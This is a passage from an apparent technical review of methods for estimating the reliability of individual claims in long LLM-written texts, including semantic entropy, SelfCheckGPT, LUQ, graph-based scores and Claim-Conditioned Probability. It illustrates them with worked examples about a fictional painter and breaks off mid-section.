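Of these texts, the LongFact and HealthBench answers are the most like reports. They cover many subjects, but the model answers a user's question from its own knowledge, whereas a report often draws on supplied documents.

Vashurin and colleagues' summarization results come from XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. They rated each generated summary with AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a text agrees with its source. The ratings therefore measure faithfulness, meaning support from the article, rather than whether the summary is true.

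Token-probability scores had a PRR of 0.33 to 0.37 on summaries by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, while scores computed from several sampled summaries had a PRR of only 0.00 to 0.09. The same sampling scores reached 0.34 to 0.39 on maths problems, where they matched or beat the token scores. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a maths problem has one correct result, whereas an article supports many different one-sentence summaries, and the samples varied in which details they picked.

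This is limited evidence about long summaries, because the summaries tested were one sentence long and made few claims, and each score applied to the whole summary. Vashurin and colleagues also did not test semantic entropy. It might have handled differences in wording better than the scores they used, but it would still have counted two accurate summaries with different content as disagreeing.

### Turning a claim back into a question

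A program can create short answers for the methods that need them. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, compared three ways of applying 19 uncertainty methods to single claims. They used 50 biography prompts and 50 LongFact prompts, with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini.

The simplest approach treats the claim as the model's entire reply to the original prompt. For Ellin, a method would score "Mara Ellin was born in 1911" as the response to a request for her biography. This is an odd response, since a biography is rarely one sentence about a birth year. This approach gave the worst results.

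Results improved when a language model first wrote a question to fit the claim, such as "When was Mara Ellin born?", and the method scored the claim as an answer to that question. The best approach also had the original model answer the question. If the new answer disagreed with the claim, the claim received the lowest possible confidence. If it agreed, the method scored the new answer instead of the claim.

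Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores nearly always helped. Even so, Bakman and colleagues report that the methods did clearly worse on long-form text than on trivia, where the best single method had a PRR of 0.78 for Llama-3-8B. The methods also did worse on LongFact's varied topics than on biographies.

### Semantic entropy rebuilt for biographies

Farquhar and colleagues proposed questioning the model again. They had first considered regenerating each sentence of a biography and measuring entropy over the new versions, but rejected this because one new sentence might describe the person's family and the next the person's profession. The entropy would then reflect the order in which the model presents facts, even if it gets every fact right.

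Their repaired method has five steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, without putting the claim's own details into the questions.
3. The model that wrote the biography gives three new, very short answers to each question.
4. The program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes their entropy.
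5. It averages the entropy over the six questions.

The fourth step uses a looser test of meaning than the short-answer version. It groups two items if at least one supports the other and neither contradicts the other. The program also assigns maximum entropy when more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", because GPT-4 often declined to answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on biographies that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The team checked the biographies' 150 claims by hand and found 45 false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two alternatives. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other also showed GPT-4 the new answers, asked ten times, and used the share of "yes" replies as the confidence. The second alternative was slightly better at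 choosing which claims to keep once more than about 20% had been discarded.

Hand labels avoid the errors of an automatic checker, but the test was small. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.09, and more if errors cluster within a few biographies. The method also takes a lot of compute, about 20 language model calls per claim.

Entropy has another weakness here, because it measures disagreement without recording which side the claim is on. Suppose the biography gives Ellin's birth year as 1911 and the program asks for the year three more times:

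| New answers | Group sizes, including the claim | Entropy | New answers that match the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911, 1911, 1911 | 4 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |
| 1911, 1911, 1913 | 3 and 1 | 0.56 | 2 of 3 |
| 1913, 1913, 1913 | 1 and 3 | 0.56 | 0 of 3 |
| 1913, 1908, 1920 | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.39 | 0 of 3 |

The second and third rows have the same entropy, although the model mostly repeats the claim in one and never does in the other. Counting the answers that match the claim would distinguish the two rows. So would the best approach in Bakman and colleagues' experiments, because it gives the claim the minimum confidence when a new answer disagrees with it.

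The new answers are not fully independent of the biography either. Farquhar and colleagues included the text before the claim in the prompt to give the model context. If that text already contains a mistake about Ellin's career, the new answers may be consistent with it.

### Questions that have several right answers

Question-based scoring did badly when Bouchard and colleagues tested it on atomic claims in 2026. They wrote one question per claim, sampled six answers and compared the answers using several measures of agreement, including semantic entropy. The table gives the range of AUROC over five models from 2024 and 2025, taking the best version of each kind of score for each model.

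| How the claim gets its score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answers to a question about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Support for the claim in ten sampled texts | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |

Asking the model to state its confidence in each claim also worked better than the question-based scores. For a biography with 25 claims, the question-based scores needed about 176 extra generations, compared with 11 for the method that samples ten more biographies.

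Bouchard and colleagues attribute the poor results to the questions. One of their examples is the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The model might correctly name a different profession each time, but the disagreement would still lower confidence in the claim. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" removes the ambiguity but reveals the answer.

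A longer statement can lead to a better question. If a sentence lists all five of Katherine Ryan's professions, the program can ask "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", and only the full list is a complete answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger units like this, often containing several atomic claims, which may be one reason their results were better.

Results for whole sentences fit this explanation. On biographies, scoring atomic claims with questions gave an AUROC 0.11 to 0.16 lower than scoring them by their support in sampled texts. For sentences, the question-based method was at most 0.05 below the best alternative. But Bouchard and colleagues wrote two questions per sentence and only one per claim, so the extra question may also have helped.

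Another likely cause is their formula, which compares the answers with one another and not with the claim. If the biography says 1911 and all six answers say 1913, the claim gets high confidence. Farquhar and colleagues had included the original claim in the comparison to prevent this. The 2026 result is therefore good evidence against measuring agreement among answers to one question per atomic claim, but weaker evidence against questioning the model in general.

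### Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification

Fan and colleagues' method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ), also asks questions but uses the answers differently. It addresses errors that sampled biographies can share. In their main example, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a career to fit. Other sampled biographies contain much the same false claims, so the claims appear well supported. When the researchers ask about the profession in a separate session, the model gives inconsistent answers.

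IUQ samples five texts and splits them into claims. For each claim, the model writes up to three questions and answers each one several times without seeing the text. It then estimates the percentage of answers that contradict the claim or any earlier claim. The average of these percentages across the questions is the claim's contradiction rate.

The method also passes some of each claim's contradiction on to the claims that follow, since errors can breed later errors. For claim number i:

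penalty(i) = Σ contradiction(j) × e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over claims j = 1 to i

The constant λ sets how quickly the effect fades. Suppose λ is 1 and the last three claims about Ellin (her birth year, Paris and the prize) have contradiction rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, while the earlier ones have 0. The penalty for the prize is then 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 0.55, and two-fifths of it comes from the Paris claim. IUQ combines the penalty with the share of sampled texts that support the claim. A claim scores well if the other texts support it and the answers don't contradict it or the claims just before it.

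The test covered six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, with 50 subjects for biographies and 50 from LongFact. These are the average AUROCs:

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy of the answers alone | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Share of sampled texts that support the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Graph linking claims to the texts that support them | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

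IUQ beat the best alternative in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on biographies, where IUQ scored 0.748 and the graph method scored 0.749. The gains are small for a test with 50 subjects per dataset, but they are consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. A shared bias is harder to rule out, because GPT-4o supplied all the labels, and each model wrote its own questions and judged its own contradictions.

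Most of the improvement comes from checking answers against claims. On biographies by four of the models, the share of supporting texts had an average AUROC of 0.825. Adding the contradiction rates raised it to 0.849, and passing contradictions on to later claims raised it to 0.856. This is consistent with the weakness in Bouchard and colleagues' formula, since answers are more useful when the method compares them with the claim.

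The questions still add much less than the sampled texts do. Support from other biographies reaches 0.833 without any questions, while the entropy of the answers alone reaches only 0.705. IUQ adds 0.02 to 0.03, but GPT-4o had to produce about 61,000 answers to score 9,000 claims, and the full procedure used 47% more tokens than the graph method.

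## LUQ and its successors: checking claims against repeated answers

Comparing a claim with other answers to the same prompt has worked better than asking new questions about it. This approach assumes that facts the model has learned recur from answer to answer, while guesses vary. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this by plotting 30 answers to each of four test questions. Correct answers mostly lie close together, and wrong ones are more scattered.

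### SelfCheckGPT

An early test of the premise came from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Human annotators checked the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The team then generated 20 more passages from each prompt and used an entailment model to compare every sentence with each of the 20. They ignored the model's neutral verdict and scored each comparison as:

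contradiction score = P(contradicts) / (P(supports) + P(contradicts))

The average over the 20 passages was the sentence's uncertainty. A second version asked ChatGPT whether each passage supported the sentence, yes or no.

Both versions had an AUPRC of about 0.93 for finding false sentences. GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 0.88 at best, and guessing would give 0.73 because so many sentences were false. In a harder test, which excluded passages that GPT-3 had entirely invented, the task was to find only the seriously wrong sentences. Both versions still beat guessing, with an AUPRC of 0.45 using the entailment model and 0.53 using ChatGPT, against 0.30. Part of the method's success on the full set therefore came from detecting passages that were wrong throughout.

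### Three versions of LUQ

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, adapted the idea to longer answers, averaging more than 200 words. LUQ stands for long-text uncertainty quantification, and it scores a sentence against another answer as follows:

support score = P(supports) / (P(supports) + P(contradicts))

This is exactly 1 minus SelfCheckGPT's contradiction score, so a single comparison gives both methods the same information. SelfCheckGPT checks one main text against the others, while LUQ checks every answer against the others and averages the results. LUQ's score therefore measures the model's uncertainty about the whole subject, such as Mara Ellin, rather than about one biography of her.

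Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of LUQ on biographies written by six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The table shows how strongly each version's uncertainty scores correlated with FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. A correlation of −1 would be ideal.

| Version | What it compares | Correlation, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| LUQ | Each sentence with each whole answer | −0.60 to −0.85 |
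| LUQ-Pair | Each sentence with the closest sentence in each answer | −0.61 to −0.86 |
| LUQ-Atomic | Each atomic claim with each whole answer | −0.64 to −0.87 |

LUQ-Atomic did best for all six models. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that ChatGPT split the text into claims for both LUQ-Atomic and FActScore, which may have favoured LUQ-Atomic. The correlation was weakest for GPT-4, which declined 13% of the prompts, all about lesser-known people, and wrote biographies that varied less in quality.

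These correlations concern whole texts, and evidence on single claims came later. A method could achieve such correlations by identifying which people a model has little information about, even if it could not find the false claims within a biography.

### When an answer leaves the claim out

Suppose a program checks the claim "Mara Ellin was born in 1911" against five sampled biographies. Two give the year as 1911, one gives 1913 and two give no birth year. The program can turn the entailment model's three probabilities into a score by taking the probability of support (entailment), by taking 1 minus the probability of contradiction (non-contradiction), or by using the LUQ formula, which leaves out the neutral class and divides the probability of entailment by the sum of the probabilities of entailment and contradiction.

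| Sampled biography | Supports | Contradicts | Neutral | Entailment | Non-contradiction | Neutral excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1911 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Born in 1911 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Born in 1913 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| No birth year | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| No birth year | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
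| Average | | | | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The three rules give nearly the same scores for the first three biographies, so almost all of the difference comes from the two that omit the year. The entailment rule scores an omission much like a contradiction, the non-contradiction rule scores it like support, and the LUQ formula scores it halfway between.

Non-contradiction gives a confidence of 0.98 to a false claim about a made-up prize that no other biography mentions, while entailment gives 0.02 to a true but minor fact that the other biographies omit.

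Bouchard and colleagues found that entailment was best at separating true single claims from false ones in all ten combinations of model and dataset. On biographies, its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.79, compared with 0.68 to 0.79 when neutral was excluded and 0.63 to 0.73 for non-contradiction. A claim that other answers leave out is therefore more likely to be false than one they repeat.

Averaging the scores over a whole text can change how they rank. On science and geography, averaged non-contradiction scores tracked the share of true claims better than averaged entailment scores did for all five models.

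### Claims and answers as a network

In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) score a claim using both the number of answers that support it and what else those answers contain. Their program samples several answers, splits them into claims and merges the duplicates. It then builds a network with a node for every claim and every answer, and links each claim to the answers that support it. A claim's confidence is its centrality, a measure of how well connected it is.

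The simplest centrality is the number of lines, which amounts to counting the supporting answers. The one that worked best was closeness:

closeness(claim) = number of other nodes / sum of the shortest distances to them

Distance is the number of lines on the shortest path. Here is a small network with three answers (A, B and C) and four claims about Ellin:

| Claim | Answers that support it | Share of answers | Closeness |
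|---|---|---|---|
| She was a painter | A, B, C | 1.00 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| She was born in Bergen | A, B | 0.67 | 6/13 = 0.46 |
| She was born in 1911 | A | 0.33 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| She won the national arts prize in 1952 | C | 0.33 | 6/17 = 0.35 |

The birth year and the prize each appear in one answer, so counting scores them equally. Closeness ranks the birth year higher because answer A also contains the Bergen claim, which answer B supports. Bergen is two steps from the birth year but four from the prize. Closeness therefore raises a claim's score somewhat when the other claims in its answer are well supported.

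Jiang and colleagues compared closeness with counting on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, using biographies and paragraphs about entities from PopQA, a set of questions on varied subjects. With ten answers per prompt, closeness had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on biographies, against 0.83 to 0.85 for counting. On PopQA, closeness had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81, against 0.76 to 0.79 for counting. False claims tended to lie further from other claims in the network.

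Part of the gain probably came from breaking ties. With five answers, counting can produce only six different scores, so many claims get the same score. When the team added the model's stated confidence to the count for GPT-3.5's biographies, AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.87, which is more than half of the gap between counting and closeness (0.89).

### The 2026 comparison

Bouchard and colleagues compared these methods. Five models from 2024 and 2025 each answered 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts on science and geography. Each model answered every prompt once to produce the text under test and ten more times for comparison. They used a small entailment model, a version of DeBERTa, to check whether each comparison answer supported each claim. The table gives AUROC for the entailment rule applied to claims, the best network score, the confidence the model stated when asked about each claim,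 and the entailment rule applied to whole sentences.

| Dataset | Model | Claims, entailment | Claims, best network score | Claims, stated confidence | Sentences, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Biographies | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Biographies | GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Biographies | GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
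| Biographies | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Science and geography | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Science and geography | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Science and geography | GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Science and geography | GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Science and geography | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

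Simple entailment was the best method or within 0.01 of the best in every row. The advantage that Jiang and colleagues had found for closeness almost disappeared. One likely reason is that Bouchard and colleagues averaged probabilities, which rarely tie, while Jiang and colleagues counted yes-or-no judgements. Jiang and colleagues also scored claims that appeared only in the extra answers, while Bouchard and colleagues scored the claims of a single text.

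The network also takes much more compute than simple entailment, which is hard to justify for a gain of at most 0.01. With ten sampled answers, it needs about 31 extra generations per prompt instead of 11, because a language model must split every answer into claims and merge them. It also needs about 750 entailment comparisons instead of 250.

Scoring claims beat scoring sentences by roughly 0.05 to 0.12, which supports the 2024 result for LUQ-Atomic. The result for LUQ-Pair did not carry over, since matching each sentence with its closest counterpart did worse on biographies than comparing it with the whole answer, for all five models. Zhang and colleagues introduced pairing because entailment models may struggle with long inputs. Their texts averaged over 200 words and the 2026 biographies fewer than 100, so input length was less of a problem. Bouchard and colleagues did not try pairing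 on atomic claims, which would have taken about 6,250 comparisons per prompt.

Going from one sampled answer to three raised AUROC for claims by about 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01, so a few samples are enough. Temperature, which controls how random the samples are, also matters. In the 2024 experiments, LUQ worked less well at low temperatures, where the answers were more alike, and stopped improving or got worse at very high ones, perhaps because too few sentences were supported by the other answers.

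Calibration was weak. The entailment scores had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science and geography, so the confidence was typically off by 10 to 17 percentage points. Closeness was similar, with an ECE of 0.09 to 0.21. This is unsurprising, since the three rules gave the 1911 claim confidences of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.79 on the same evidence. The raw values depend on a somewhat arbitrary decision about omissions, and they need adjusting against labelled claims before being read as probabilities.

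The study also relies heavily on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which split the texts, merged the claims, wrote the questions for the question-based methods and graded every claim. It was also one of the five models tested. GPT-4o agreed with about nine in ten of its grades, but no second model repeated the splitting, and AUROC can change with the splitter. DeBERTa supplied the entailment scores, so at least the simple method's confidence scores did not come from the model that graded the claims.

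### Deleting the least confident claims

Jiang and colleagues proposed deleting every claim below a threshold and rewriting the rest as a new answer. In the 2026 comparison, deleting half of the claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies raised the share of true ones from 0.72 to about 0.90, but it also removed many correct claims. Out of every 100:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 72 | 28 | 100 |
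| Kept | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Deleted | 27 | 23 | 50 |

The deletion removes 23 of the 28 false claims but also 27 of the 72 true ones, so more than half of the deleted claims are true. With a perfect ranking, deleting only 28 claims would have removed every false one.

The remaining claims are those that most answers contain, such as a person's nationality and profession, so the edited biography is likely to be more generic as well as shorter.

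A program can recover some of the lost content by drawing on all the sampled answers. Jiang and colleagues pooled the claims from five GPT-3.5 answers about each of 180 people and kept the most confident ones. Pooling gave a better trade-off for texts with many claims, but starting from a single answer was more accurate for short texts made up of only the safest claims. At a threshold where 95% of the remaining claims were true, closeness kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative score. This practical difference is larger than one would expect from the AUROC figures, although the alternatives were count-based scores, not the averaged probabilities from the 2026 study.

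### Errors that every answer repeats

Checking claims against repeated answers fails when a model gives the same wrong answer each time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on short questions from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

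The team then tested detection methods on each kind of error separately, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the ranges of AUROC over the four models and both datasets:

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
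| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because the team selected them for perfect agreement. Values fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little, which makes them look less certain than the errors. The results for the other methods are more informative, because they also do worse on repeated errors, which suggests that switching from agreement to token probabilities offers little protection against them.

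A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

If larger models make fewer errors that vary between answers, agreement should become less useful as models improve. The results in *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) partly fit this prediction. On TriviaQA, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but only about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. On short questions from PopQA, it was lower for Llama (0.67) than for the other two (0.77 to 0.79), so the kind of question evidently matters as well as the model.

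DECK sorts errors by whether the model repeats the answer and whether it assigns the answer's tokens high probability. Chauhan calls repeated, high-probability errors "entrenched" and argues that only a separately trained model acting as judge can detect them. But on TriviaQA answers by GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, judges did no better overall than agreement between repeated answers, at 0.63 to 0.65.

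Subject matter also affects the share of errors that a model repeats. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave models the same multiple-choice questions in differently structured prompts. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, changed its answer on 52% of the questions in Med-HALT, a medical test. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it changed its answer on only 23%, though it got about 80% of the questions wrong. Agreement between answers would be a poor guide to such repeated errors. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detection methods mostly track consistency rather than correctness.

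All of these measurements come from short answers or multiple choice. Chauhan describes how to apply the DECK categories to single claims in a long text but leaves testing this to future work. The deletion figures give a rough indication for biographies. Of every 100 claims Gemini-2.5-Flash made, 28 were false, and about 5 of those 28 (18%) had scores in the upper half. Some of these will be errors that most of the sampled answers repeated, and others may be true claims that the grader mislabelled.

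### True details that appear only once

The opposite failure occurs when the other answers leave out a correct claim. Bouchard and colleagues didn't count how often this happens, but their data show that answers to the same prompt vary widely in content. A biography by GPT-4o-mini made about 23 claims, while the ten sampled biographies of the same person together contained about 75 distinct ones. If the samples were about as long as the original, each distinct claim appeared in only about three of them on average. For the other models and the second dataset, the average would be between three and five.

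Many of the rarer claims will be false, but many true claims also get low scores. For every 100 claims, the program deleted 50 with low scores, and 27 of those were true. Omission may not explain all of these low scores, since a model can also contradict a correct claim in some of its answers.

How much we can infer about a claim from a single mention depends on how often the model is right. Manakul and colleagues found that a sentence was probably false if it contained a word that rarely appeared in the other passages, but 73% of all sentences in their data contained an error. In the 2026 biographies, between 65% and 79% of the claims were true, depending on the model, so a detail was much more likely to be true before its rarity was considered.

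The scores did worse on science and geography than on biographies, but variation in content probably isn't the main reason. For four of the five models, the number of distinct claims relative to answer length was lower on science and geography.

Asking about a detail directly avoids the problem of answers that omit it, but the question may again have several right answers. The wording of the original prompt may also reduce omissions. Zhang and colleagues asked for each person's birth, education, career milestones and awards, so more of the answers should include a birth year or a prize. In further tests, they varied the temperature and the number of samples but not the prompt.

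## Claim-Conditioned Probability: from word probabilities to claims

Sampling looks for disagreement by generating more texts, but a single text already provides some of the same information, because at each word the model also gave probabilities to words it did not write. Fadeeva and colleagues introduced Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) in 2024 to use these probabilities. CCP checks whether each alternative word would have changed what the claim says, and lowers confidence in the claim only for the alternatives that would.

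### Finding the words behind a claim

Token probabilities exist only for the original text, but the claims come from a splitter that rewords it. The model that wrote Ellin's biography never generated the sentence "Mara Ellin studied sculpture in Paris", so it has no token probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues gave ChatGPT each claim along with the original sentence and asked it to list, in order, the words in the sentence that express the claim. Here the list should be "studied", "sculpture", "in" and "Paris". The order helps identify the right "in", because the word appears four times in the biography's second sentence.

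This step failed for about 5% of the claims from biographies by Vicuna 13B. ChatGPT either gave no answer or listed words that were not in the original sentence, which can easily happen when the splitter has paraphrased. If "won the national arts prize" became "Mara Ellin was an award-winning artist", "award-winning" would not match any word in the original sentence. Fadeeva and colleagues left the unmatched claims out of their tests, so the results don't count these failures. In practice, these claims would get no score.

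*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by cutting up the original text instead of rewriting it. Its program starts a new piece at each punctuation mark or function word (or run of them), so every piece consists of tokens that the model generated. The program takes 0.2% as long as generating the text and always gives the same result. But many pieces make no sense alone. For example, the program would split "studied sculpture in Paris" after "sculpture", and nobody can check "in Paris" without the rest of the sentence.

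### Combining token probabilities

Suppose the four matched words had probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.80. Four simple methods can combine these into one score, and *UQLM* (2025), a Python package for uncertainty estimation, includes all of them for scoring whole responses.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.80 | 0.14 | Falls with every extra word |
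| Length-normalised | Fourth root of the product | 0.62 | Dilutes a single doubtful word |
| Minimum | Lowest of the four | 0.40 | Ignores all the other words |
| Maximum entropy | Highest entropy at any of the words | 1.44 nats | Rises when several true continuations fit |

Fadeeva and colleagues call the product "maximum probability". The minimum can also be decided by a single name that the tokenizer splits oddly. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) uses the least confident span instead of the least probable token, which raised AUROC by 0.09 on English-to-Thai translations. That gain was only in detecting which translations contained an error, not in locating the error.

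### Why a correct word can have a low probability

None of the four rules accounts for what the alternatives mean. Suppose the model gave these probabilities for the word after "studied". The last column shows whether each version supports "studied sculpture", according to an entailment model.

| Next word | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| sculpture | 0.40 | supports |
| carving | 0.15 | supports |
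| painting | 0.20 | contradicts |
| drama | 0.05 | contradicts |
| in | 0.20 | neutral |

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty, and all three are present here. The alternative "in" reflects uncertainty about which claim to make next, since the model could have gone on to say where Ellin studied. "Carving" reflects uncertainty about wording. "Painting" and "drama" reflect uncertainty about content, since each would have stated a different fact. Only uncertainty about content suggests that the claim may be false, because a biography is just as accurate if it gives its facts in another order or in other words.

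Semantic entropy also removes the effect of wording, but it still counts a change of topic as disagreement.

### The formula

CCP isolates uncertainty about content with a conditional probability. Given that the next word names a subject of study, how probable is this particular subject? By the definition of conditional probability, with everything also conditional on the text so far:

P(meaning | claim type) = P(meaning and claim type) / P(claim type)

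Fadeeva and colleagues assume that each meaning belongs to only one claim type. "Sculpture", for example, can only be a subject of study. The numerator is therefore P(meaning), the total probability of all the words that express the meaning. The denominator is the total probability of all the words that would make the same type of claim.

The entailment model sorts the words. An alternative that supports the original has the same meaning, one that contradicts it makes the same type of claim with different content, and a neutral one belongs to some other claim. This gives:

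CCP(word) = Σ P(supporting words) / (Σ P(supporting words) + Σ P(contradicting words))

The chosen word counts as supporting itself. For "sculpture":

CCP = (0.40 + 0.15) / (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.55 / 0.80 ≈ 0.69

Adding "carving" raises the raw probability from 0.40 to 0.55, and leaving out "in" raises it further, to 0.69. CCP's formula has the same structure as LUQ's support score, but it compares single words instead of finished texts.

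The program uses the ten most probable alternatives for each word. Many words consist of several tokens, so the program extends each candidate into a whole word. Function words such as "in" automatically score 1. The claim's confidence is the product of its word scores.

For the full claim about Paris, suppose the alternatives to "studied" were "moved" and "married", both judged neutral, and the only alternative to "Paris" was "Oslo", judged a contradiction. "Studied" then scores 1 and "Paris" scores 0.80, so the claim's confidence is 1 × 0.69 × 1 × 0.80 = 0.55, compared with a raw product of 0.14. This claim is false, so a higher score is not in itself an improvement. CCP is useful only if it raises the scores of true claims more than those of false ones, and the derivation can't guarantee that.

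### How much depends on the entailment model

The calculation treats painting as contradicting sculpture, but a person can study both. A strict entailment model could reasonably call "studied painting" neutral, and the score would change a lot:

| Verdicts | Calculation | Score for "sculpture" |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table of alternatives | 0.55 / 0.80 | 0.69 |
| "Painting" is neutral | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.92 |
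| "Painting" and "drama" are neutral | 0.55 / 0.55 | 1.00 |
| "Carving" contradicts | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same word probabilities can therefore indicate anything from even odds to complete certainty. Birth years are easier to handle because a person has only one. A person can have several professions, awards and places of study, so for these the method relies on the entailment model to treat two compatible facts as if they contradicted each other.

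### Tests on biographies

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of famous people written by seven models from 2023 and 2024, with 100 prompts in each language. The English labels came from FActScore. People checked the claims in the other languages and a sample of 100 English claims. The table gives AUROC, and its last column shows the results of asking the model whether each claim is true.

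| Language and model | Labels | CCP | Product | Length-normalised | Maximum entropy | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | FActScore | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| English, Vicuna 13B | FActScore | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| English, Jais 13B | FActScore | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| English, GPT-3.5-turbo | FActScore | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
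| English, Vicuna 13B (sample) | People | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | People | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | People | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | People | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | People | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

CCP came first in every row, which is good evidence that looking at the meaning of the alternatives helps. The scores are modest in absolute terms. The Arabic result for GPT-4 is barely above guessing, though only about 15 of the 200 claims in that test were false.

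CCP scored 0.78 on human labels and 0.66 on FActScore's labels for the same model, but most of the gap comes from the human-labeled sample being easier, since CCP scored 0.74 on that sample with FActScore's labels too. The sample has about 30 false claims, so the margin of error is roughly 0.11, which is larger than CCP's lead of 0.06 over FActScore itself.

Fadeeva and colleagues attribute the weak result on GPT-3.5-turbo to OpenAI's service, which returned only five alternatives per token. This is probably not the whole explanation, because AUROC fell by only 0.02 when they cut the number of alternatives from ten to five for Vicuna 13B. Every other method also did badly on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its errors may have been harder to detect from its probabilities.

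All the methods did worse as the text went on. AUROC was highest for the first two sentences, lower for the first five, and lowest for the whole biography. Models tend to begin with well-known facts and move on to more obscure ones, and the proportion of Vicuna's claims that were supported also fell with length.

A similar pattern appears within sentences. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) studied biographies by ChatGPT and found that 9% of the first six words in a sentence were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. Yet token probabilities gave more false alarms at the start of sentences and missed more errors at the end, probably because earlier words make later ones more predictable.

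### Which parts of the method matter

Fadeeva and colleagues changed one part of CCP at a time on Vicuna's biographies, where the full method had an AUROC of 0.66.

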